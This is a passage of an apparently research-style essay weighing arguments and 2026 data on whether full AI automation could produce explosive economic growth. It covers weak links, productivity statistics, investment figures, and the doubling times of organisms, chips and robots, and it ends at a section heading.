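The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* sets his figure, a 0.71% rise in American productivity over ten years in total, against scenarios by Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by as much as 18% a year. Acemoglu's estimate dates from 2024 and rests on a simple product:

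productivity gain = share of tasks AI affects × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

The website Price of Thinking lists his inputs as roughly a fifth, a quarter and 27%, which multiply to about 1.4%. The 27% applies only to labour costs, which make up a little over half of the tasks' cost, so the gain falls to about 0.7%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. That is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the result. Making each of three inputs a little more than twice as large raises the result tenfold.

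Both figures are estimates of the effect of using AI on existing tasks over one decade. The formula leaves out discoveries that AI might make and output that is reinvested in more AI workers. It also takes the share of tasks worth automating as given, and a 2024 estimate of that share depends heavily on what AI could do at the time. The calculation is therefore of little use for predicting the effects of full automation. But even Aghion and Bunel's higher figure would raise growth from 2% to less than 3%, so explosive growth would require AI to do far more than make today's office work cheaper.

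### Does a weak link contradict full automation?

Critics usually name weak links such as management, marketing or robotics. Carl Shulman replies that if these still hold the economy back because they need people, then AI cannot yet do everything that people do. Critics who raise this objection have therefore dropped his starting assumption of full automation. They may have good reasons to expect automation to stop short, but that is a separate claim.

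Jones's slides present a successful phone as the result of a chain of design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer management, any of which can fail. An AI with capable robots would do all of these. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth would explode once machines could do every task, as it does in their model. Moll and Imas could also accept this without changing their forecast, since they claim only that it won't happen in the next 10 to 15 years.

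Shulman's reply does not cover every weak link. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and political systems may be slow to change. These limits could remain even when production needs no workers. People may also want a human for some services, however capable the machines are.

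Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* distinguishes two kinds of human work. Some work is essential to growth, meaning that output would eventually stop rising if the amount of that work stayed fixed. Other work is valuable but doesn't limit the rest of the economy. Restrepo shows that, given enough computing power, the economy eventually automates all the essential work, because an essential task that still depends on people becomes so valuable as everything else expands that it is worth almost any amount of computing to automate it. Some of the other work can stay with people indefinitely without slowing growth.

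Jones and Tonetti suggest some jobs that people might keep, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a business deal and playing professional sport. Their model treats every task as essential, so if even 3% of tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. But these jobs differ widely. Rewiring buildings could delay the construction of factories, though a capable robot could do that work. Professional sport may always need people, but a country can build power stations without it.

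However, if people spent most of their income on human carers, performers and athletes, those services could still hold down GDP growth. Restrepo's argument would then apply better to physical production than to GDP.

### Why the two sides talk past each other

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model has little in it that is specific to AI. An economist from ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. Dominic Coey considers this reasonable for explaining past growth, but he doubts that it will persuade anyone who thinks AI will change how growth works. Among the changes he suggests to the model are these:

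- Research could focus on the tasks that hold growth back. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern.
- AI research could speed up further AI research. The model has a single stock of ideas, so progress in AI can't feed on itself separately from progress in general.
- Digital workers could form a new kind of labour that grows with investment.
- AI could help people with the tasks they keep. In the model, better machines don't make a person more productive at a task that the person does alone.

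Coey also questions whether numbers calibrated on more than 40 years of data will stay the same. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier results, each dollar of research may yield more than it used to.

The suggestion about directing research is plausible, because the largest profits lie where a scarce task holds back everything else. But strong incentives don't guarantee quick results, as Jones illustrates with self-driving cars. In 2005, driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Companies had strong reasons to automate driving, but they still took decades to get from a working demonstration to a service that could replace some drivers. An optimist can answer that those companies were building a machine for one task, whereas an AGI could learn many tasks at once.

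In his post, Coey explains why Jones and Tonetti's projections may be too low, but he doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be. That would require calibrating a model that includes his proposed extensions, and he admits that building such a model is much harder than proposing them.

A large survey suggests that better information about AI's abilities would not settle the argument. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected it to grow 2.5% a year, so the boldest statements by AI executives do not represent the typical AI employee in the sample.

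In a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the surveyed experts expected growth of about 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

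That 4% is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, but it isn't a forecast of growth under full automation. AI can surpass people at many tasks and still leave many weak links, and the economists' argument is strongest in that case. The survey shows that experts expect moderate growth even after rapid progress, but they have never observed such an economy, and the agreement of the medians is weak evidence about who is right.

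### How long would the last tenth take?

The remaining dispute is whether full automation happens at all and, if it does, how long the last tasks take. Jones and Tonetti's model makes the second question concrete. As long as machines and people keep a roughly constant share of income, and after the model's other influences on productivity have faded, growth in output per person is about

0.5% + (automation rate / 0.7)

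The 0.5% is the improvement in people, the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 0.7 is 1 minus the elasticity of 0.3. The table applies this to three automation rates and shows how long each would take to reduce the share of tasks done by people from 10% to 1%.

| Automation rate | Growth in output per person | Time from 10% of tasks left to 1% |
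|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (private business since 1950) | 3% a year | 135 years |
| 4.2% a year (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 7% a year | 55 years |
| 18% a year | 30% a year | 13 years |

Explosive growth before full automation would therefore need machines to take over the remaining tasks about ten times as fast as they have since 1950, and four times as fast as they did in the computer industry. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rate required for 30% growth would fall somewhat, to about 13% a year.

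If each remaining task needs its own machine, years of testing and changes to the business around it, as driving did, then 13 years seems too short for the last tenth, and growth of a few per cent a year seems reasonable. But if a single AI system can learn most of the remaining tasks within a few years of each other, and robots can follow, the historical rates are a poor guide to how long the last tenth would take. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

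## If AI is so powerful, why is growth not rising already?

Even someone who expects full automation by 2040 might think growth should be picking up by now, because if machines take over work gradually, the economy should speed up gradually too. Rob Wiblin put this objection to Carl Shulman in their 80,000 Hours interview. A dollar buys billions of times as much computation as it did in the early days of computers, yet growth has been flat or falling for fifty years.

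Some people in the AI industry find the question awkward. Stephen Messer, who runs an AI company, writes in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026) that he asked a room of well-known technology founders why GDP growth wasn't soaring, and they laughed nervously.

Shulman answered that computers have so far done only a narrow range of tasks, and that until very recently all the world's chips together could do very little computation compared with the world's brains.

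### Narrow tasks and the one-fifth estimate

Adding computers could only produce more of the few things that computers were good at, while twice as many people can do twice as much of every kind of work. Shulman's example is Japan, which has few natural resources per person but became rich with a large and productive population.

"Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations by hand. A cheap machine now does the work of millions of such people, but this hasn't made the economy richer by millions of salaries. Extra arithmetic adds little value when the rest of the economy can't keep up, which is the weak-link argument again.

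Shulman estimates that each doubling of computation has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or roughly 15%. At that rate, a billionfold increase in computation (about 30 doublings) multiplies revenue by only 64. If AI could replace people throughout the economy, he would expect each doubling of computation to bring a full doubling of revenue or more.

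He gave no source for the one fifth, but it fits Jones and Tonetti's finding that computers' share of American business income fell while chips improved enormously. It also makes his first answer testable, because the ratio should rise as AI learns to do more kinds of work.

Recent spending suggests that it has risen. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while computing capacity tripled each year. Each doubling of capacity therefore came with an increase in spending of about 74%. Computer prices also suggest a rise. They fell for decades, but in the third quarter of 2026 they rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.

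However, most buyers are companies that hope to sell AI services later. A speculative bubble would raise the ratio just as usefulness would. Better evidence would be customers paying AI companies in proportion to the computation they use.

Software development is one of the first places to look for real effects, and the old pattern persists there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, each doubling of it went with about a quarter of a doubling in releases, close to Shulman's ratio for computers in general. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and get it to users. With an elasticity of 0.5, the weak-link formula gives the same gap if writing code is a little over a third of the work behind a release.

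It's also possible that some of the extra code belongs to unfinished projects or isn't worth much. In either case, the increase in coding speed is a poor measure of how much more software the economy gets.

### Ten million chips and eight billion brains

Shulman's second answer is that AI chips still add little to the computation done by human brains. He assumes that one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he spoke in 2024, performs about as much computation as a human brain. Adding ten million H100s in a year would then increase the world's 8 billion brains' worth of computation by about 0.1%. Older machines were much weaker. Shulman likens them to the brains of ants and flukeworms, so we shouldn't expect doubling their number to double the economy.

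Ten million a year is realistic. At $30,000 each, they would cost $300 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five American companies building most of the AI data centres invested $381 billion in 2025, though this also paid for buildings, power equipment and some things unrelated to AI.

The assumption about the brain is much less certain. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, which matches Joseph Carlsmith's best guess for what it takes to do a brain's work. But one of his main methods, which estimates the computation in signals between brain cells, gives anything from 10^13 to 10^17. The table shows how this range affects Shulman's comparison. The last two columns show how long a stock of ten million H100s would take to grow to match all human brains, first if capacity kept tripling every year, and then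 if spending stayed constant while the price of computing halved every two and a half years.

| Calculations a second to match a brain | Ten million H100s compared with all human brains | Years to match them, capacity tripling yearly | Years to match them, constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 12.5% | 2 | 7 |
| 10^15 | 0.125% | 6 | 24 |
| 10^16 | 0.0125% | 8 | 32 |
| 10^17 | 0.00125% | 10 | 41 |

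On Shulman's assumption about the brain, his second answer stops holding between the early 2030s and about 2050. The pace of investment affects that date more than a tenfold error in that assumption would. Capacity can't keep tripling for long by the same means as in 2024 and 2025, because spending that grows 2.4-fold a year would rise from 2.4% of American GDP to a third of it in three years. Only a much larger economy could afford to keep increasing spending at that rate.

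Counting brains also understates how much the chips would add. Most of the 8 billion people are children, retired, asleep or not at work for some other reason at any moment, whereas a chip can run all 8,760 hours of the year. If about 3.5 billion people work some 2,000 hours a year each, ten million chips running constantly would add a little over 1% to the world's working hours, ten times Shulman's percentage.

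They could also do the best-paid work first. Elsewhere in the interview, Shulman prices skilled mental work at $100 an hour. At that rate, a machine equal to one brain would do nearly $900,000 worth of work a year, and ten million of them would do almost $9 trillion worth, more than a quarter of American GDP. So much extra labour would lower wages, so the true value would be smaller, but it would still be noticeable.

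The small number of chips explains why computers didn't transform the economy in 1990 or 2010, but the number of chips alone no longer explains much. If ten million H100s have only a small effect on output today, the main reason must be that their software can't yet do most of what a skilled person does.

### Could this explain away any lack of growth?

The argument therefore depends heavily on the first answer, which is easy to abuse because whenever growth fails to rise, an optimist can say that AI still does too few tasks. Wiblin saw this problem and asked where the world now stood between machines that do 0.1% of human tasks and machines that do all of them, since at 50% growth should already have picked up somewhat. Shulman didn't give a percentage, but replied that hardware had only just become powerful enough and that software had been inefficient too. Programs for tasks such as recognising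 images had recently improved enough to get similar results with a hundredth of the computation.

Without a separate estimate of how much AI can do, the answer can account for the past but can't predict anything. Epoch AI's GATE model, for example, produced growth of over 20% a year once AI could do 30% of economically useful tasks. Anyone who thinks AI can already do 30% of tasks cheaply has to explain why growth is nowhere near that. Either AI can do fewer tasks than that, or the model leaves out something important, such as the time firms need to adopt new tools.

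Ordinary growth today is good evidence that AI's reach in the economy is still small. It provides almost no evidence about what would happen after full automation, because nobody on either side thinks that has happened yet. It is some evidence against very early dates for full automation, because an AI close to doing all work should already be doing a lot of it.

### American growth in late 2026

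The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter, and the annual rate shows how much it would grow if that pace lasted a whole year.

One strong quarter is little evidence of a new trend. The bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.4%, nearly a percentage point lower. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth rising from about zero in early 2025 to 4% a quarter later, then falling to 0.2% by the end of the year.

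Output per hour of work is a better measure of what AI does for the economy, because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

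That is a real improvement, and statisticians may revise the latest figures upward, because they calculated them before raising their estimate of output. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have caused all of it. The faster rate is also close to the long-run growth rate of American output per person.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP when companies build the data centres it runs on and when people use it to produce more. So far, most of the visible money has gone into building data centres.

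Wachter and Wachter calculate that investment by the five big data-centre builders equalled 0.6% of American GDP in 2022 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026. These are the companies' worldwide totals, so they overstate what was spent in the United States. Still, the forecast increase for 2026 alone equals about 1.2% of American GDP. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added a similar 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

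Much of that disappears once imports are subtracted. GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and then subtract $30,000 for the import. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn does this calculation for the third quarter and finds that imports of computers and chips nearly offset the effect of investment in computers and software.

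Chinn's investment figure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly employs American workers. Data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). That increase is less than 0.2% of GDP, and some of it displaces other building. The National Memo notes that firms in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

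The building boom contributes more to world growth than to American growth, because chips imported from Taiwan count towards Taiwan's output. But building adds to growth only while it is increasing. If the five companies' spending levelled off, even at a trillion dollars a year, it would add nothing to further growth, so any lasting acceleration has to come from using AI.

Sales are a rough measure of use. Messer reports that businesses spent $30 to $40 billion on generative AI in 2025, about 0.1% of American GDP and around a tenth of what the five builders invested. Sales have risen steeply since, but even ten times the 2025 figure would be only about 1% of GDP. Customers may get more value from AI than they pay for, and many people use it free, but an industry of this size can't yet add much to the growth of a $31 trillion economy.

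### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for decades while productivity growth stayed low. Economists call this the Solow paradox. It lasted until the mid-1990s, when productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to about 3% and stayed there for roughly a decade.

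Electricity took even longer. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, factory owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. That often meant a new building, and owners were reluctant to abandon their old ones. Manufacturing productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s.

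The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a day. It buys an AI system and assigns ten people to retrain staff and redesign procedures. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people's work is valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count new procedures as output. Later the firm makes 120 units with the same 100 people, and its productivity appears to jump. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

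Messer cites a 2025 US Census Bureau working paper that found this dip among early industrial users of AI. He expects AI to take five to eight years to show up clearly in productivity, compared with fifteen for computers. His prediction warrants caution because his company sells AI to businesses, but so far it fits the data as well as any other.

The J-curve fits partly because it is hard to contradict at this stage, since a fall in productivity would look like the dip and a rise like the climb. The current figure of 2.2% shows no dip across the whole economy, though that may only mean too few firms are reorganising at once to pull down the average.

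The history of lags doesn't support a forecast of explosive growth either. When the gains from computers arrived, they raised American productivity growth by about one and a half percentage points for a decade. The current investment boom is similar in size to the internet boom of the 1990s. Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth* puts the rise in AI-related capital spending since early 2020 at about 1.2% of GDP, against 1.5% over the equivalent period of the internet boom. If AI follows the precedent of computers, growth might reach 4% a year.

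Optimists have to argue that AI will break the pattern, and they have one good reason to think it will. People had to redesign the factories, and people learn slowly, but an AI able to do all mental work could do the redesigning itself. New companies could also start without any old procedures to replace. The introduction to Shulman's interview describes a scenario in which companies run entirely by AIs drive out those that wait for human decisions. This would shorten the delay after AGI arrives, but not for today's systems, which still depend on people to reorganise the work around them.

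### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Total growth may be a poor early warning, but other changes should appear before it accelerates. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for some of them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which growth accelerates sharply because computers can easily replace other inputs, including labour.

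If the economy were nearing explosive growth, productivity growth should be speeding up. Owners of capital should be receiving a larger share of national income, since machines would be doing more of the work. Computers and software should make up a growing part of all capital, and the capital stock should be growing faster than output.

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income was rising, as his theory required, but so slowly that explosive growth would still be many decades away.

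Data from 2026 would improve some of the results:

- Workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune.
- AI infrastructure rose from 3.3% of American private investment in 2022 to a forecast 13.7% in 2026, by Wachter and Wachter's figures.
- Productivity growth is higher than in the 2010s but no higher than in the late 1990s.

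The second change is the most striking, though it reflects what companies expect from AI more than what they have gained from it. The fall in labour's share is harder to interpret because it began around 2000, when the share was about 63%, and economists have proposed many causes, including weaker unions and the market power of large companies. The share has fallen ten points in 25 years, and at that rate it would take more than a century to reach zero. The decline would have to become several times faster for Nordhaus's test to indicate a singularity within a couple of decades.

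### Kurzweil's failed forecast

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made an early forecast of the kind that Nordhaus was testing. In a 2001 essay, he argued that accelerating technology would let the American economy grow by more than the 3.5% a year that policymakers then thought safe. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024. These were 2004, early in the housing bubble, and 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later versions of the essay.

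In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil argues that GDP statistics miss much of the growth. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the computer he used as a student, which cost $3.1 million in 1963, but it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. Free services hardly count. He estimates that social media earned about $36 billion from advertising in the United States but gave its users over $1 trillion of value a year.

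GDP does miss some of the benefit, as he says, but by his own numbers the missing part is too small to hide explosive growth. American GDP was then about $21 trillion, so adding the whole trillion would have raised it by 5%. Spread over the roughly 15 years in which social media grew, that is an extra 0.3 percentage points a year. FAI also points out that this defence undermines any hope that AI will pay off government debts, because governments can't tax value that never appears as income.

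Computing kept getting cheaper, as Kurzweil expected, but he wrongly assumed that faster economic growth would follow. Forecasters who infer rising GDP directly from rising AI test scores make the same assumption. But his mistaken forecast isn't evidence about full automation, because he predicted faster growth from computers that could do only a few kinds of work.

### What would tell the two sides apart?

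Some current forecasts are bold enough that they could soon be proven wrong. FAI quotes Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about the middle of 2027, and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. An OpenAI employee known as Roon expects growth above 5% in 2027. Moll and Imas report that Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* suggests growth could reach 30% a year or more within the decade. They also note that a model published by Anthropic projects double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. Their own baseline is 4 to 5%.

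Investors appear to expect something in between. Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to become for current spending to break even. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to American GDP in total by 2030, or about 1 to 12 points a year on average. Even the top of that range is well short of explosive growth. The method also assumes that the companies are investing sensibly, but a whole industry can misjudge its investments, as telecommunications companies did in the late 1990s.

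FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020 to see what would count as a break with the past. A single quarter of growth at a 10% annual rate would fall outside the model's 99% prediction interval, but a quarter at 5% would not. Roon could therefore turn out to be right without showing that anything unusual had happened, and the 4.3% growth of late 2026 is even weaker evidence of a break.

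The drawback of waiting for that 10% quarter is that it could come very late. Suppose AI produces 1% of GDP and its contribution doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows 2% a year.

| Year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 7 | 38% |

For the first two years, nobody could tell this economy from one in an ordinary boom by looking at GDP. The economists reply that Baumol's cost disease would stop the doubling.

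The two sides therefore disagree about how much more customers will pay for AI each time the supply of computation doubles, which can be measured before any effect on GDP appears. The measure should exclude investment in data centres, which reflects only what companies hope to earn. If customers' payments keep nearly doubling with each doubling of computation, even once AI is a large industry, then Shulman is right that AI is unlike earlier computing. If the ratio of payment growth to computation growth falls back towards one fifth, weak links are still limiting growth. Software should give an early indication, because AI already does so much of the coding. The test there is whether releases start to rise as fast as the amount of code.

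## How quickly living things, chips, robots and solar panels reproduce

Once machines can do every job, the economy can grow only as fast as machines can build more machines. Carl Shulman, who expects a doubling time of well under a year, told 80,000 Hours that energy production might eventually double every month. Nobody has run an industry that reproduces itself without people, so he argues from comparisons with organisms, which can multiply in hours or days, and with chips, robots and solar panels. Within a year, chips and robots may earn back their cost, and solar panels may produce as much energy as it took to make them.

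### How fast organisms multiply

Shulman says that cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, which is a cautious figure. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* (Yu, Liberton and colleagues, 2015) describes a strain that doubled in 1.9 hours at 41 °C, under constant bright light and with extra carbon dioxide. A close relative that many laboratories use took about 4.1 hours.

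His doubling time of a couple of days for duckweed, a small floating plant, fits only the faster species. The fastest on record doubles in 29.3 hours under controlled conditions, according to *The World Smallest Plants (Wolffia Sp.) as Potential Species*. Two species grown for food take four to five days, based on figures in *Duckweed (Wolffia globosa, Wolffia arrhiza, and Lemna minor) as novel therapeutic food*.

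Fruit flies are a closer match for an automated economy because they have brains, legs and wings. Shulman says they can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) roughly calculate an even faster rate. At 29 °C an egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days if every egg survived, doubling roughly every day. For a more conservative comparison, they use rats, whose population can double in about six weeks.

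Organisms grow this fast only in short bursts, when food and space are plentiful. If one gram of duckweed kept doubling every two days, it would outweigh the Earth in about six months.

### Do bigger and more complicated things take longer?

Rob Wiblin objected that larger and more complex things take longer to reproduce, citing examples from nature. Bacteria double in hours and insects in about a week, while human populations grow by perhaps 4% a year at best, doubling in 18 years. He suspected that the many different materials in an industrial economy would also slow its growth.

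Shulman agreed that the trend is real, but the best data show that size alone slows growth less than Wiblin's examples suggest. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022) compared the maximum growth rates of over 900 kinds of organism. A hundredfold increase in body mass roughly halves the maximum growth rate among animals and single-celled organisms that eat other matter. The drop is only about 30% among plants and algae, and bigger bacteria grow faster than smaller ones among those that don't photosynthesise.

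The usual physical explanations, such as the difficulty of supplying nutrients to a large body, predict that growth rate drops by about 70 to 80% for a hundredfold increase in mass. Because the real decline is smaller, Lynch and colleagues propose that much of it comes from harmful mutations. Large species have small populations, in which natural selection is worse at removing mutations that slow growth slightly. If they are right, part of the slowdown wouldn't apply to factories, because factories don't inherit mutations.

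However, their study measures how fast a body gains mass, not how fast a population doubles. A large animal has to mature before it can breed, and that delay accounts for much of the gap between flies and humans. Mass also isn't the same as complexity. Wiblin's worry about an economy with thousands of different materials and machines is mostly about coordination, which a study of body size can't test.

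Shulman explains the trend mainly by food. A wild animal spends much of its energy finding its next meal, so it can't grow at full speed. Farmers remove that limit for chickens, which grow very large in six weeks. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* reports that some chickens of that age have leg bones twice as wide as those of an adult red jungle fowl, their wild ancestor.

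Plentiful food is only part of the explanation. *Rapid behavioral assay using handling test provides breed and sex differences* reports that a meat chicken took 101 days to reach 1.8 kilograms in 1957 but only 32 days in 2001, and that genetic selection produced 85 to 90% of the improvement. This supports Shulman's argument in one way, because it suggests that redesign can speed up growth a lot even in a complicated organism. But chickens depend on farms, feed mills and hatcheries that they don't help to build, whereas an automated economy would have to build its own equivalents.

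He also points out that a person takes about twenty years to acquire adult skills, and every child has to start again, whereas developers can train an AI on thousands of chips at once and then copy the result onto any number of others. Copying removes the main reason that skilled human workers are slow to multiply, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to make the chips.

### What the comparison with organisms proves

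Some organisms with bodies and simple brains copy themselves within days, so the laws of physics allow complicated objects to replicate that fast. This doesn't show that an industry of steel mills, ships and chip factories can do the same, or that anyone knows how to build an industry that could.

A duckweed plant makes all its parts on the spot from water, air and dissolved nutrients, while a robot may contain copper from one continent and chips from another. Small size also speeds up reproduction, because a small object has more surface for its volume and can take in material faster. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat doubling times of days or weeks as an upper limit on speed that industry might approach with very small machines, in a late stage they call nanotechnology. They don't expect the first robot factories to double that fast.

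Machines that reproduced as fast as flies would not be enough, because they must also be able to make everything else in the economy. Flies can't follow arbitrary instructions as a computer can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that flies don't have to deal with property rights or planning approval. But it also notes that industry would face no predators and that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They could accept slow growth for a year to build something that then multiplies faster.

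### How quickly a chip pays for itself

In 2024, Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000. With software that could do work people are paid $100 an hour for, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous running.

Shulman concedes that although an H100 may match a brain in computation, it has much less memory, so a single chip couldn't hold a mind of human size. He suggests spreading one large model over 1,000 chips and running it on thousands of problems at once. The average output per chip would be similar, as long as there were enough separate problems to work on.

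A short payback time shows how much people would want more chips, but not how fast anyone could make them. Someone who buys a chip today pays for only a tiny part of the factory, because the factory will make chips for years. To double the supply, someone has to pay for a second set of factories up front.

Shulman illustrates this with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's best chips. He puts its 2022 revenue at about $70 billion and the value of its plant and equipment at about $100 billion. If customers also had to pay for a complete new set of factories within one year, their bill would rise from $70 billion to $170 billion, making prices about 2.4 times as high. Shulman argues that AI labour would be worth so much that buyers could easily afford this.

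He is right about an expansion over one year, but the cost rises steeply for faster expansions. The table extends his reasoning, on the assumption that the price of a finished H100 rises in proportion to TSMC's prices.

| Time allowed to pay for a new set of factories | Price of an H100 | Time for the chip to earn back its price |
|---|---|---|
| Many years, as in 2024 | $30,000 | 12 days |
| 1 year | $73,000 | 1 month |
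| 3 months | $201,000 | 2.8 months |
| 1 month | $544,000 | 7.5 months |

On these figures, chips could earn enough to pay for doubling their number about every three months, but no faster. If their number doubled every month, a chip would take more than seven months to earn back its price, which is too slow to pay for that growth. If it took ten H100s to do one person's work, the shortest doubling time would rise to about 11 months.

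The table is too pessimistic in one respect, since much of the $30,000 was profit and design costs, which needn't rise with the cost of factories. But it is too optimistic in others, because wages wouldn't stay at $100 an hour with millions of chips competing for the same work, and the calculation leaves out data centres, power stations and the factories of TSMC's suppliers. To double its output of the most advanced chips, TSMC would need more of the lithography machines that print them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, so ASML and its suppliers would have to expand too. High profits would encourage all these firms to hurry, but each would still have to wait for its suppliers to build what it needs.

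### How quickly a robot pays for itself

Shulman puts the price of an industrial robot at $50,000 to $100,000 and thinks that, with good enough software, one could replace several factory workers. Two other calculations are more explicit:

| | Davidson and Hadshar | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a humanoid robot | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly pay of the worker it replaces | $40,000 | $50,000 |
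| Work done compared with one worker | 6 times (3 for longer hours, 2 for greater skill) | 5 times (for longer hours) |
| Yearly running costs and wear | not counted | $25,000 |
| Payback time | 5 months | a little over 5 months |

The two results agree mainly because they use the same price and similar wages, so they aren't independent evidence. Both also describe robots that can do everything a manual worker does. Today's humanoid robots can't, and machines that could might cost more.

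Davidson and Hadshar explain why five months is too short a doubling time. Suppose a robot factory normally spreads its construction cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles in one year, the new factories have to pay for themselves in that year, so the construction cost per robot rises tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots could cover the extra cost if their number doubled every two years.

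That estimate in effect treats the whole price of a robot as factory cost. If factories account for only a fifth of the price, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about 13 months. But the right share is hard to know, because it has to include factories all the way back to the mines. A robot maker buys motors, metal and electronics, and part of what it pays for them covers its suppliers' factories.

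Davidson and Hadshar suppose that half the cost of building a robot might currently go to human mental work, such as design and management, which AI could do almost for free. That saving lowers their estimate to about a year or less.

They give more weight to a different method, which compares the value manufacturers add each year with the value of their capital. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they would need about two years to produce value equal to their own capital. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four. They also expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing human workers with robots. This method also gives an estimate of a year or less.

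The two-year figure comes from real data, but the improvement from AI is a guess. The ratio also leaves out the equipment of mines, railways and power companies. Manufacturers depend on that equipment, and an expanding economy would have to build more of it. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and they give the initial doubling time as about a year in some passages and a few years in another.

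Actual growth has been slower. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong, but their manufacturers could draw workers, materials and machines from a much larger economy. An economy expanding as a whole has no such outside supply.

### Construction delays

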